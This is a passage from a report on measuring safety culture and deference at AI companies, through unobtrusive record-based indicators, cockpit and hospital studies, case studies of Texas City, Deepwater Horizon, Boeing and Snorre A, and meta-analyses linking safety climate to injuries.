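Reviewers depend on the company for access, and sometimes for their fee or next contract. They may also come to like the staff and accept the company's explanations. Embedded assessors, who work inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee, are especially exposed to this. When a plant's own staff do the review, they may share the assumptions they are supposed to examine.

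LOSA teams can include observers from outside the airline, whose judgements are a reference point for the others. DNB brings in colleagues who have not worked with the bank under review. An AI company's assessors could also send a sample of their notes, with names removed, to an outside coder. If agreement between the assessors and the coder, measured by kappa, falls over time, the assessors may have started to adopt the managers' view of the company.

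As a second check, assessors could recode their notes from the first month after six months, without an outsider and without looking at the original labels. If they now label as "reasoned answer" what they once labelled "dismissal", their standard has slipped.

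## Which traces in an AI company's own records reveal deference?

A tester's comments on old reports, messages to managers and closed alerts are already on file when an assessor arrives. Staff produced them to get their work done, so the assessor's presence cannot have influenced them. The records also show what people did, which they may be unwilling to disclose in surveys or interviews.

### Measuring culture without asking anyone

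Psychologists call a measure unobtrusive if it relies on material that people produced anyway, not on their answers to a researcher's questions. Reader, Gillespie and colleagues (2020) reviewed such measures of organisational culture in *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations*. They found 35 articles with 135 indicators, based on sources such as annual reports, staff emails and executive pay. One type of indicator counts how often employees mention collaboration in online reviews of their company.

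The reviewers judged that 48% of the indicators had good or promising validity, meaning there was at least some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Indicators based on text did better than those based on company practices. Lawsuits against a company, for instance, may reflect the people who sue more than the company's values. Over two-thirds of the indicators concerned integrity, a focus on results or a supportive "clan" culture, so an AI company can take a method from this research but few ready-made measures of deference.

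Hospitals allow a stricter test of such indicators, because researchers can compare them with deaths. For *Stakeholders in safety* (2020), Reader and Gillespie collected 2,017 patient complaints from 59 UK hospital organisations. Two coders graded each report of a clinical error or neglect from 1 (low severity) to 3 (high), and gave other problems, such as car parking, a 0. Hospitals with more severe complaints tended to have more deaths than expected, with a correlation of 0.27. This correlation is too weak to identify a dangerous hospital, but the number of complaints, a computer's count of negative words, and the number of incidents that staff reported had no significant link with deaths. An assessor therefore has to read what the warnings are about as well as count them.

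In *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, Gillespie and Reader later used automated language analysis to study patients' online reviews. According to the London School of Economics, they analysed almost 150,000 reviews from 2013 to 2019. Hospital death rates were associated with the incidents patients described online, but not with those staff reported. Many of these patients had first tried and failed to raise the problem inside the hospital.

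An AI company also hears from outsiders, such as customers and independent researchers who test its models. If a researcher publishes a fault they had reported to the company months earlier, an assessor can look up who received the report and what that person did with it.

### Nine indicators for an AI company

The table applies this approach to a frontier AI developer. Nobody has tested these nine indicators on one, so the warning signs are reasons to ask questions rather than proof of a problem. All the indicators are indirect, and *Unveiling the Unobtrusive*, from Ethical Systems, notes that such measures may disagree with a company's internal measurements or with reality. The last column therefore gives an innocent explanation to rule out first.

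| Indicator | Source | Behaviour | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first observation to escalation | Test logs, incident tickets | Silence | The delay grows as a release date approaches | Staff are checking a weak signal |
| Share of reviews with a recorded objection | Minutes, comments on documents | Silence or deference | No objection in ten reviews in a row | Staff settled their disagreements beforehand |
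| Share of objections that changed a decision or got a reasoned reply | Minutes, decision records | Unheeded warnings | Less than half, or much less for junior staff | Managers replied in person |
| Runs stopped by junior staff | Training logs | Deference | None in a year in which senior staff stopped several | Automatic checks caught the faults first |
| Exceptions to the safety policy, and renewals | Register of exceptions | Normalisation of deviance | Managers renew the same exception twice or more | The policy is out of date |
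| Alerts closed without follow-up | Monitoring system | Routine adherence | The share rises, or staff close alerts within seconds | The alerts repeat a known harmless case |
| Use of anonymous channels | Totals from the channel's operator | Silence towards managers | Anonymous reports rise while signed ones fall | The company has just advertised the channel |
| Departures from safety teams | Personnel records, exit interviews | Unheeded warnings | More people leave than from similar teams | Competitors pay more |
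| Who speaks in review meetings | Notes or transcripts | Deference | The person who ran the tests says nothing | Everyone had read that person's report |

The median delay before staff escalate a problem is easy to get wrong, because it should include problems they have not yet escalated. Suppose testers notice ten problems. They escalate six, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 days, and a month later have still not escalated the other four. The median delay is 2.5 days for the six but 5 days for all ten, because the four open cases belong at the slow end. If a company leaves out open cases, it will look faster the more problems its staff fail to escalate.

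An assessor should draw a random sample of odd test results each month and follow each one forward. This is fairer than searching backwards from a known accident, which makes any message expressing doubt look like a warning.

A run of reviews without an objection is more worrying at a company where objections used to be common. If a quarter of its reviews used to include one, ten in a row without any would happen by chance only about 6% of the time (0.75^10). If only one in twenty did, the same run would be unremarkable.

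When a run was stopped, the assessor should find out who first proposed stopping it. The log shows whose account halted the run, but that account may belong to a manager who acted on a junior engineer's advice.

Counting only new exceptions misses the old ones that managers keep renewing. If a company grants four exceptions every quarter, each for three months, and all of them lapse on time, four are in force at any moment. If managers renew every one, sixteen are in force by the end of the year.

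OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents shows that a developer can have the data it needs to check how staff handle alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor gives each suspicious case a severity level and alerts staff to investigate. According to the newsletter AINews, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in roughly five months and went to human review. That is about 200 a month, few enough for a second person to recheck a sample. If that person rechecked 50 closed alerts and found 3 that had needed more work, the estimated error rate would be 6%, although the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%.

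Many of OpenAI's alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, which is an innocent reason for closing an alert quickly.

Departures are weak evidence on their own because safety teams are small. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year, a team of 20 would lose two people on average, but it would lose four or more by chance in about 13% of years. Exit interviews can show whether the people who left had raised concerns that nobody answered.

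Speaking time can be misleading too. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents. First officers and flight engineers took more speaking turns than captains (7,403 against 6,725), yet their safety concerns were listened to less. An AI company could likewise have its junior testers talk a lot in meetings and still ignore them.

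### Silence or unheeded warnings?

Suppose staff say they noticed 60 dangers in one quarter. According to the records, they raised 24 of these with someone who could act, and 6 of the 24 led to action or a reasoned reply.

Share raised = 24/60 = 40%

Share answered = 6/24 = 25%

Of the company's 60 dangers, 36 never reached anyone who could act, which shows a problem with silence. Another 18 reached such a person but got no proper answer, which shows a problem with unheeded warnings. The overall figure, 6 out of 60 properly answered (10%), does not distinguish between these problems. Another company could have the same 10% if its staff raised 54 of their 60 dangers and its managers properly answered only 6.

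The remedies differ as well. To get staff to raise a larger share of their concerns, the company has to make speaking up safer and easier, for example with a protected channel or a way to pause a test without confronting anyone. It has to change what managers do if it wants a larger share of those concerns answered. It could name a person who must answer each recorded concern by a set date, and have someone outside the project check the answers.

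Doubling either the share of dangers that staff raise or the share of those that managers answer would raise the number of answered dangers from 6 to 12. But if staff raised 48 dangers and managers still answered a quarter, 36 warnings would go unanswered, twice as many as before. If staff still raised 24 and managers answered half, only 12 would go unanswered.

People may also become less willing to give warnings when earlier ones go unanswered. Noort and colleagues found that junior crew spoke up less in accidents where safety concerns got a poor response. In a hospital study summarised by AHRQ, feedback about errors was among the factors most closely associated with how often staff thought errors were reported. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that a company where people give few warnings and those warnings go unanswered should start by answering them.

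The cockpit transcripts also show that speaking up does not always prevent an accident. Crew members voiced a safety concern in all but two of the 172 accidents. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light to guide their landing, and the plane stalled. Other warnings came too late to help. The study covered no safe flights, so we can't tell from it how often speaking up prevents accidents. Pilots in immediate danger have a stronger reason to speak than a tester with doubts about next month's release.

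To calculate the share answered, an assessor needs a rule for what counts as a reasoned reply. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) offers one, developed from conversations between pilots and air traffic controllers. It sorts replies into six kinds:

- **Implementing:** the listener acts on the concern.
- **Declining:** the listener engages with the concern but does not act, because it is mistaken or the request is not feasible.
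- **Questioning:** the listener asks for more information.
- **Elaborating:** the listener adds to the group's understanding of the problem.
- **Dismissing:** the listener rejects or ignores the concern.
- **Token listening:** the listener agrees but then does not act accordingly.

The first four count as engaging with the concern, so a manager who refuses to delay a release still gives a proper answer by explaining that the odd result came from a known fault in the test. Writing "Great catch, we'll look into it" and then doing nothing doesn't count, so the assessor has to check what happened after the reply. A case should also stay open if the manager has only asked a question, since the manager may never return to it.

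Three coders applied the tool to 110 transcripts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. But declining, dismissing and token listening were rare, and the coders differed notably in how often they used these labels. An AI company and its critics would probably disagree about these kinds of reply too.

The two shares are also inexact. The 60 dangers come from people's memories and the 24 concerns from records, and three testers may each have counted the same fault. Even if the 24 concerns were a random sample of a larger set, the true share answered could be from about 10% to 47%. Both shares omit dangers that nobody noticed.

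### Why fewer reports can be bad news

Many companies count the safety concerns that staff report, and a 1996 study by Edmondson shows why a board should be careful about welcoming a fall in that number. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper, medical investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight hospital units by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and receiving confidential reports from staff. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days.

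Units whose members thought more highly of the nurse manager's coaching had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors, and she attributed the result to staff in these units being more willing to report them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

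The way the errors were found supports Edmondson's explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart reviews also found. With only eight units, this gap could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from those detected.

The arithmetic is simple:

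Reports = problems × share reported

If an AI company has 100 problems in a quarter and staff report 40% of them, it receives 40 reports. If the number of reports falls to 20 the next quarter, the company may have halved its problems to 50, or it may still have 100 and staff now report only 20% of them because a manager punished someone for speaking up.

An independent search for problems, like the hospital investigators' chart reviews, can help tell these cases apart. Each quarter, auditors could re-examine a random sample of test logs without looking at staff reports, then check what share of the problems they found had already appeared in those reports. If staff had reported 12 of 30 such problems in one quarter and 6 of 30 in the next, the share would have fallen from 40% to 20%. With samples this small, the decline could be due to chance, so the auditors would want to see it continue.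 Auditors will also miss some problems, especially subtle ones, and staff may be worse at reporting those.

### When staff know that someone is reading

Records lose some of their advantage once staff learn that an assessor is analysing them. A tester who would have typed "I don't believe this result" may phone a colleague instead. Written objections then become rarer, and the company appears more deferential than it is. Managers, by contrast, may write thoughtful replies to impress the assessor. Reader and colleagues recognise that unobtrusive measures don't rule out such efforts.

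The more serious objection is that a system that detects disagreement in messages also reveals who disagrees. A company could use it to find a troublesome engineer before that engineer complains to a regulator. Even if nobody at the company intends this, staff have good reason to fear it, and that fear can keep them silent.

Even in cockpits, where pilots have long worked with recorders, recordings remain sensitive. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* notes that Canada's Transportation Safety Board keeps cockpit transcripts out of its accident reports because it considers them privileged.

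An AI company can avoid much of the problem by not using private messages, which none of the nine indicators strictly requires. Test logs can show when someone first saw a fault, and a note-taker can record who speaks in a meeting. The company should tell staff which records it uses and promise not to discipline anyone based on the analysis. An outside host could do the counting and withhold results for small groups, as with surveys. But if the first sign of a concern appears only in a private message, the assessor will underestimate how long staff kept it to themselves.

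The indicators can also become targets. If managers need to show a recorded objection in every review, someone will raise a trivial one. If they need to answer every concern within five days, they may send everyone the same reply. An assessor can guard against this by reading a random sample of objections and replies, and by comparing related figures. If objections double but the number that identify a real danger stays the same, the extra ones were probably raised only to meet the target.

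If one AI agent runs a test, another writes the summary and a person clicks "approve", the record may contain thousands of words but no human judgement about the danger. An assessor who finds no objection might suspect deference when in fact nobody had considered the danger closely enough to object. The company should record each point where a person could have stopped the work, who that person was and what they opened before approving. Someone who approves 200 summaries in a month, at a median of 20 seconds each, is probably not reading them.

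A person who approves an agent's summary without reading it is showing routine adherence. A person may also read the summary, doubt it and approve it anyway, assuming the agent knows better. This resembles deference, but the agent is not the person's superior. To test whether human approval adds anything, the company could plant faulty summaries among sound ones. If an approver caught only 3 of 10 faulty summaries, the approval would be a weak safeguard, and the assessor would have to ask the approver why they approved the other seven.

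## What did surveys find in companies that later had disasters?

Some companies measured their safety culture shortly before a serious accident, so we can compare what staff told them with what investigators found afterwards. At BP's Texas City refinery, consultants found grave problems, and senior executives did not step in. Boeing's own survey found that many of the employees who certify its aircraft felt under pressure, about two years before the first 737 Max crash. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, fewer than half the workers felt they could report their own mistakes without reprisal, yet the reviewers thought the rig's culture was fairly strong. On Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, a survey gave a favourable picture that two inquiries later contradicted.

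### Texas City: managers accepted the findings

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at the Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Two months earlier, on 21 January, a consultancy called the Telos Group had delivered a report on the refinery's safety culture.

The manager of BP's Texas City refinery asked for the "brutal facts" in late 2004, a year in which three people died at the site. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), Telos consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. Staff thought BP rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. Many who had been hurt at work felt blamed for their injuries. Staff also described dangerous conditions that persisted after they had told managers,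 because "the unit cannot come down now". The consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve".

In a safety plan dated 15 March, the refinery's managers wrote that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences" and would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Management may have made staff more afraid to report in 2004, when the refinery manager stepped up punishment for breaking rules to create a "culture of discipline", although the policy was supposed to spare genuine mistakes.

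The site's managers accepted the Telos findings and took them to two BP vice-presidents in February. BP had ordered the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%, and the refinery manager had persuaded it to restore less than half of that. The managers now asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget. BP's senior refining executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery manager summarised the report for all supervisors and told them that safety so far in 2005 "may be the best ever".

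The injury rate was the wrong figure to rely on, because it measures personal safety. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety tasks the site completed fell from 95% to 79%, and the manager in charge of them linked the fall to BP's 2003 decision to stop counting them towards bonuses. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by taking a drop in complaints about rude answers as a sign that its models had become less dangerous.

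The refinery's records also showed a danger that staff might not have mentioned in any survey. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer history that showed it, which looks like normalisation of deviance.

Two months was too short to change the refinery's culture, but BP could have postponed the start-up, which went ahead with faulty instruments and too few staff, or moved the occupied trailers that stood dangerously close to the unit. A survey result this bad was a good reason to check the next risky operation more carefully, even though a culture survey doesn't show which unit will fail.

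BP later "strongly disagreed" with the Chemical Safety Board's conclusion that the whole company had a poor safety culture (Pitcher, 2007). That dispute hardly affects the value of the Telos report, because the refinery's managers had accepted its findings before the explosion.

### Deepwater Horizon: a good verdict despite fear

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP leased from Transocean. Eleven people died. After four earlier fatal accidents in its business, Transocean had wanted to know more about its safety culture. According to Energy Voice, it commissioned a review from Lloyd's Register, a risk-management company, in November 2009. Two inspectors visited Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010, five weeks before the blowout. They spoke to at least 40 workers, in focus groups and individually,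 according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites the New York Times.

The most worrying result comes from Chernoff (2010), in *Study*, where only 46.3% of participants felt they could report having caused a potentially risky situation, for example by damaging equipment, without reprisals. This would be 19 people if 41 answered. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 61%.

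Energy Voice reports that about 54% of Deepwater Horizon's workers feared reprisals, compared with 43% across the four rigs in the review. The 54% seems to be everyone who did not choose a reassuring answer, so it may include undecided workers. Few people responded, so the difference between Deepwater Horizon and the other rigs could also be due to chance.

Yet the reviewers judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). They found that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and that supervisors were supportive, but noticed that the figure on reprisals seemed to contradict this. *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* (2010), a copy of a Reuters story, reports that they suggested much of the fear probably came from incidents of dropped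 objects. One worker was "petrified" of dropping something from a height, for fear of being fired rather than of hurting anyone.

The reviewers may have been right about the cause of the fear, but this was a poor reason to discount it. Workers who expect to lose their jobs over a dropped tool may hide other mistakes too. The two results don't really contradict each other, because it is easier to point out a hazard than to admit having caused one. At an AI company, a tester may feel free to criticise a colleague's evaluation but hide an error in their own, so an assessor should ask about both.

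The summary report on the company's North American rigs is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the blowout, so the company could not have acted on the full results beforehand. It may have heard some findings earlier.

It is also doubtful that fear of reprisals caused the disaster. The Chemical Safety Board mainly criticised how BP and Transocean managed the risk of a major accident, and did not trace the blowout to a worker who was too frightened to speak up. For example, the crew thought Transocean's procedure for planning risky work was sound, but the board found the company had not properly applied it at this well. The crew also judged safety by the rate of injuries that kept people off work, which is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Inspectors could have learned more by comparing the written procedure with the plans people used.

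Energy Voice reported that a separate inspection of the rig found at least 36 pieces of equipment in poor repair. Equipment faults are easier to interpret than a favourable opinion of management, though some may have had nothing to do with the well.

Even after the disaster, experts disagreed about the companies' safety cultures. *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011) reports that the Coast Guard condemned Transocean's "poor safety culture", including poor maintenance and bypassed alarms. For the court case, BP commissioned an assessment from Kathleen Sutcliffe, one of the researchers behind the idea of deference to expertise, who concluded that BP had built a "well elaborated safety culture". The Chemical Safety Board objected that this assessment had not covered whether BP followed its own risk policies at the well. The Coast Guard and Sutcliffe were judging different companies, but the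 board's objection to Sutcliffe's assessment shows that a verdict can depend heavily on whether the assessor examines a company's policies or how staff apply them.

### Boeing: pressure on the people who certify aircraft

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the company's aircraft meet safety rules, though Boeing pays them. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 Max covers the survey in its chapter on production pressure.

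In October 2018, about two years after the survey, a Lion Air 737 Max crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors the committee identified.

The 39% is fairly strong evidence that something was wrong, because the answer was unflattering. But the figure covers Boeing's representatives in general, so it does not show how many of those working on the 737 Max felt pressure. Nor does it show whether any of them approved something they thought unsafe, since people can feel pressure and still resist it.

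According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee also found, for example, that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. A survey of such staff should ask whom they told, because answers to "Did you tell anyone?" would not show whether a concern had reached the regulator or only the company.

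The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes (Claims Journal, 2020).

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture in 2020. The panel of industry and government experts reported on 26 February 2024 and found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers. According to Koenig (2024), employees who check the company's planes still questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. They had some reason to, because although the panel thought Boeing's reorganised management of these employees was better, managers could still punish them through pay or through the ranking that decides who is sent home without pay in a downturn, as summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024).

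The panel's report came out too late to warn of the next accident. Seven weeks earlier, on 5 January 2024, the cover over an unused door opening had blown off a 737 Max 9 in flight. The review was already under way by then, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. The report shows that employees still feared retaliation after two crashes and a reorganisation. It doesn't show whether the problem had grown or shrunk since 2016, because its finding came from interviews and can't be compared with the 39% from a survey. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

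Staff who test AI models are in a similar position when outsiders rely on their results but the developer decides their pay. A ban on dismissing them for a bad result would still let managers withhold a pay rise or promotion, so an assessor should also ask about pay and promotions.

### Snorre A: a favourable survey before a blowout

In November 2004, the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre A platform while preparing the well for reuse. Gas escaped under the sea around the platform, and the incident came close to a disaster before the crew regained control. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) traces the incident to a business culture in which improving performance had come to govern safety-critical work.

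Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, with favourable results. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared those results with two investigations into the blowout, one by Norway's petroleum safety regulator. The investigators described a very different culture. Because of this mismatch, Antonsen questioned whether such surveys can predict major accidents at all.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. People on the platform may have given the answers they thought were expected, or they may have sincerely believed that safety was good because they were used to the way they worked. The survey may also have asked about everyday safety on the platform, while the investigators looked at how Statoil had planned a particular well operation. In that case both could be right, because a crew whose members trust one another and take care on deck can still receive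 a bad plan from onshore.

The crew's recovery from the blowout gives some support to this last explanation. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the recovery to the crew's imagination, and a survey of the same crew may have reflected that strength. But a good survey result would not have shown that Statoil's wells were safe.

Hindsight may have affected the investigators too. They knew the well had blown out, so an ordinary shortcut could look like a symptom of bad culture. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian accident investigations, warns that investigators who blame "poor culture" may stop looking for other causes too early. It also suggests that companies may respond by enforcing rules more strictly, as BP's managers had done at Texas City. Snorre A is strong evidence that favorable survey results can precede a serious accident, but weaker evidence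 that the survey was wrong about everything it measured.

### Where the warnings were lost

| Case | Time before the harm | Finding | Response before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Two months after the report | Blame, ignored dangers and fear of a catastrophe | Site managers accepted it, but senior executives did not intervene |
| Deepwater Horizon | Five weeks after the visit | Fewer than half could report their own mistakes without fear | Reviewers judged the culture strong, and the summary came too late |
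| Boeing | About two years after the survey | 39% of authorised representatives had felt undue pressure | The pressure persisted, and the FAA opened inquiries only after the crashes |
| Snorre A | The year after the survey | A favourable picture | The survey gave Statoil little reason to act |

Only Texas City closely fits the pattern of a survey finding the danger and managers ignoring it. On Deepwater Horizon, workers gave a worrying answer, but the inspectors explained it away. Boeing's survey found pressure, but it couldn't show what that pressure had led anyone to approve. Snorre A's survey results would have reassured a board, even though it had reason to worry.

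These cases called for different remedies. A better questionnaire would have helped little at Texas City, where managers already had the facts but needed money and permission to stop unsafe work. On Deepwater Horizon, the inspectors could have reported the fear of reprisals separately and immediately, instead of including it in a favourable overall judgement. On Snorre A, an assessor would have had to examine how people planned and carried out well operations, as well as ask about their attitudes.

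The surveys also described the workplace better than they described decisions made above it. Deepwater Horizon's crew felt that they could solve problems on the rig but had little influence at divisional or corporate level. At Texas City, executives outside the refinery made the decisive budget choices. Similarly, an AI company's testing team could speak openly without its concerns ever reaching the chief executive. To detect this, an assessor would have to trace a concern from the tester to the person who approves the release.

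### The bad surveys that nobody hears about

These four cases are famous, or at least known to researchers, because a serious accident followed. Telos's findings became public through an accident investigation, Boeing's survey through Congress, and the review of Deepwater Horizon through the press. Lloyd's Register described its reports as confidential. If the rig had finished the well safely, outsiders would probably never have learned that its workers feared reprisals. Nobody keeps a list of companies that had equally bad survey results and then no accident.

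Without that list, nobody can tell how well a survey predicts disasters. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 sites will have a disaster. Two surveys each give a bad result at 8 of those 10 sites, but their results differ at the other 990.

| Survey | Bad results at disaster sites | Bad results at other sites | Chance of disaster after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 8/206 = 3.9% |
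| Worthless | 8 of 10 | 792 of 990 | 8/800 = 1.0% |

A bad result on the informative survey raises a site's chance of disaster from 1% to almost 4%, while a bad result on the worthless survey leaves it at 1%. But someone who studies only the 10 disasters can't tell the two surveys apart, because both had bad results at 8 of those 10 sites. Even with the informative survey, 96% of bad results come from sites that will have no disaster.

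There is some evidence from workplaces that had similar problems but no similar disaster. Lloyd's Register visited three Transocean rigs besides Deepwater Horizon, and The New York Times' *Oil Rig's Owner Had Safety Issue at 3 Other Wells* (2010) reports that nearly 40% of workers interviewed on the four rigs thought the company investigated past problems strictly to find someone to blame. Only Deepwater Horizon blew out that spring, and one of the other rigs was drilling a relief well to help stop the leak.

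Britain's safety regulator inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009 and found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. These inspections are less well known than the one on Deepwater Horizon. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) describes a near miss in December 2009, when oil and gas flowed up a well and onto a Transocean rig in the North Sea. It is unclear whether that rig was one of the four. If it was, the inspection looks more useful than it would if we counted only disasters.

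The same problem affects hazards other than fear. Nine months after the Texas City explosion, the United Steelworkers union surveyed its local branches at 71 US refineries. EHS Today's *Union Survey Finds BP Texas City Problems Pervasive Across U.S. Refineries* (2007) reports that 90% of the 51 that replied, or about 46 refineries, had at least one of the conditions that led to the explosion. The conditions were dangerous and worth removing, but a regulator who found one could not have used it to tell which refinery was likely to explode next.

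A bad survey result can be correct even if no accident follows. Managers may have acted on the result and prevented an accident, and that case will look exactly like one in which the survey was wrong. A dangerous site can also go years without an accident by luck. To judge a survey fairly, researchers need to record what managers did about each result and count near misses as well as disasters.

After a disaster, it is also easy to pick answers from a long questionnaire that support a particular account of it. After the blowout on Deepwater Horizon, a journalist could quote workers' fear of reprisals and Transocean could quote their confidence in their supervisors, both from the same review. If a healthy company asks 20 questions, each with an independent 10% chance of producing an alarming answer, the chance of at least one alarming answer is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The real chance is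 lower because answers to related questions tend to go together, but a company should still decide before the survey which answers would count as a warning.

Companies also tend to commission such reviews when they are already worried. Texas City had three deaths in the year of the Telos survey, and Transocean called in Lloyd's Register after four fatal accidents. Surveys may therefore seem to predict disasters partly because earlier accidents prompted them. Managers at Texas City could already see that leaks were increasing and safety work was unfinished. The Telos survey added staff's explanations for these problems and evidence that people throughout the refinery expected something worse.

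## Do better scores go with fewer accidents?

Groups with better safety climate scores tend to have fewer injuries, but the link is modest and most of the evidence concerns accidents far smaller than a disaster. Researchers have compared scores with accident records across many teams, factories and military units. Unlike case studies of disasters, these comparisons include workplaces that scored just as badly but had no disaster.

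### What the combined studies found

Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show that safety climate and safety performance go together. Single studies were often too small to settle the question, so later researchers turned to meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The estimate here is a correlation, which is 0 if scores and accidents are unrelated and approaches −1 as the link between better scores and fewer accidents gets stronger.

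Christian and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety. Accidents and injuries correlated only weakly with one person's view of the safety climate (−0.14), but more strongly with the shared view of a work group or organisation (−0.39). *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies of injuries that happened after the safety climate survey from studies of injuries that happened before it.

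| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view and injuries | 27 samples, 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's view and injuries | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's view and later injuries | 11 samples, 448 groups | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's view and earlier injuries | 10 samples, 251 groups | −0.29 |
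| Beus and colleagues | One person's view and earlier injuries | 32 samples, 16,011 people | −0.16 |

The results for groups may be stronger because each person is rarely injured, so an individual's record contains little information. People who share a view of their workplace may also behave more alike.

For an assessor who wants to predict accidents, −0.24 is the most relevant figure. Suppose a group's climate score is above the median. If both scores and injuries follow a bell curve, the chance that the group will also have fewer injuries than the median group is

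1/2 + arcsin(0.24)/π ≈ 0.58

A useless score would give 50%, so this is a small improvement. Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, depending on the setting, so a questionnaire may work well in one industry and fail in another. None of these studies included a frontier AI developer.

*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) gives some reason to think the general pattern would carry over. The job demand that mattered most differed by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most variance in all of them. A supportive environment is a much broader quality than the freedom to contradict a superior, though.

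The estimates from 2009 and 2010 are still the ones to start from, because two newer meta-analyses cover related but different subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022) examines leaders' behaviour, and *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combines 157 studies of safety training.

### Does a poor climate cause accidents, or the reverse?

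Accidents can lower safety climate scores by changing how staff see their employer. If a worker breaks an arm on a machine that managers had promised to repair, colleagues will probably rate the safety climate lower in the next survey. Their low score would then be associated with an injury even if the climate had done nothing to cause it. Beus and colleagues point out that many studies described as tests of whether climate affects injuries counted injuries from before the survey, so they tested whether injuries affect climate instead.

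The correlation with earlier injuries (−0.29) was slightly stronger than the one with later injuries (−0.24), but Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and it could easily be due to chance. They report that an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) found a stronger correlation with later accidents (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22). Clarke combined results for individuals and groups, which may explain the disagreement. Scores seem to both reflect past accidents and help predict later ones, but nobody has shown which link is stronger.

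Surveying people before an accident does not show what caused it either. The broken machine could injure someone in March, lower the survey score in April and injure someone else in May. The April score would predict the May accident without having caused it. To rule this out, researchers have to compare groups that had similar accident records before the survey.

Accidents can also raise scores. Desai and colleagues (2006) studied 147 US Navy squadrons and found that safety climate scores tended to be higher after minor or moderately severe accidents, perhaps because commanders then put more effort into safety. They found no such effect after major accidents. The result is tentative because they knew only the year of each accident. Still, a board that sees its safety score improve has reason to check whether something went wrong shortly before.

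Climate scores also seem to become less predictive over time. In the 11 samples that measured climate before injuries, the link between the two was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period. The length of that period, which averaged about nine months, accounted for 39% of the variation between results. At an AI company that reorganises its teams several times a year, an annual survey may be too old to be useful much of the time.

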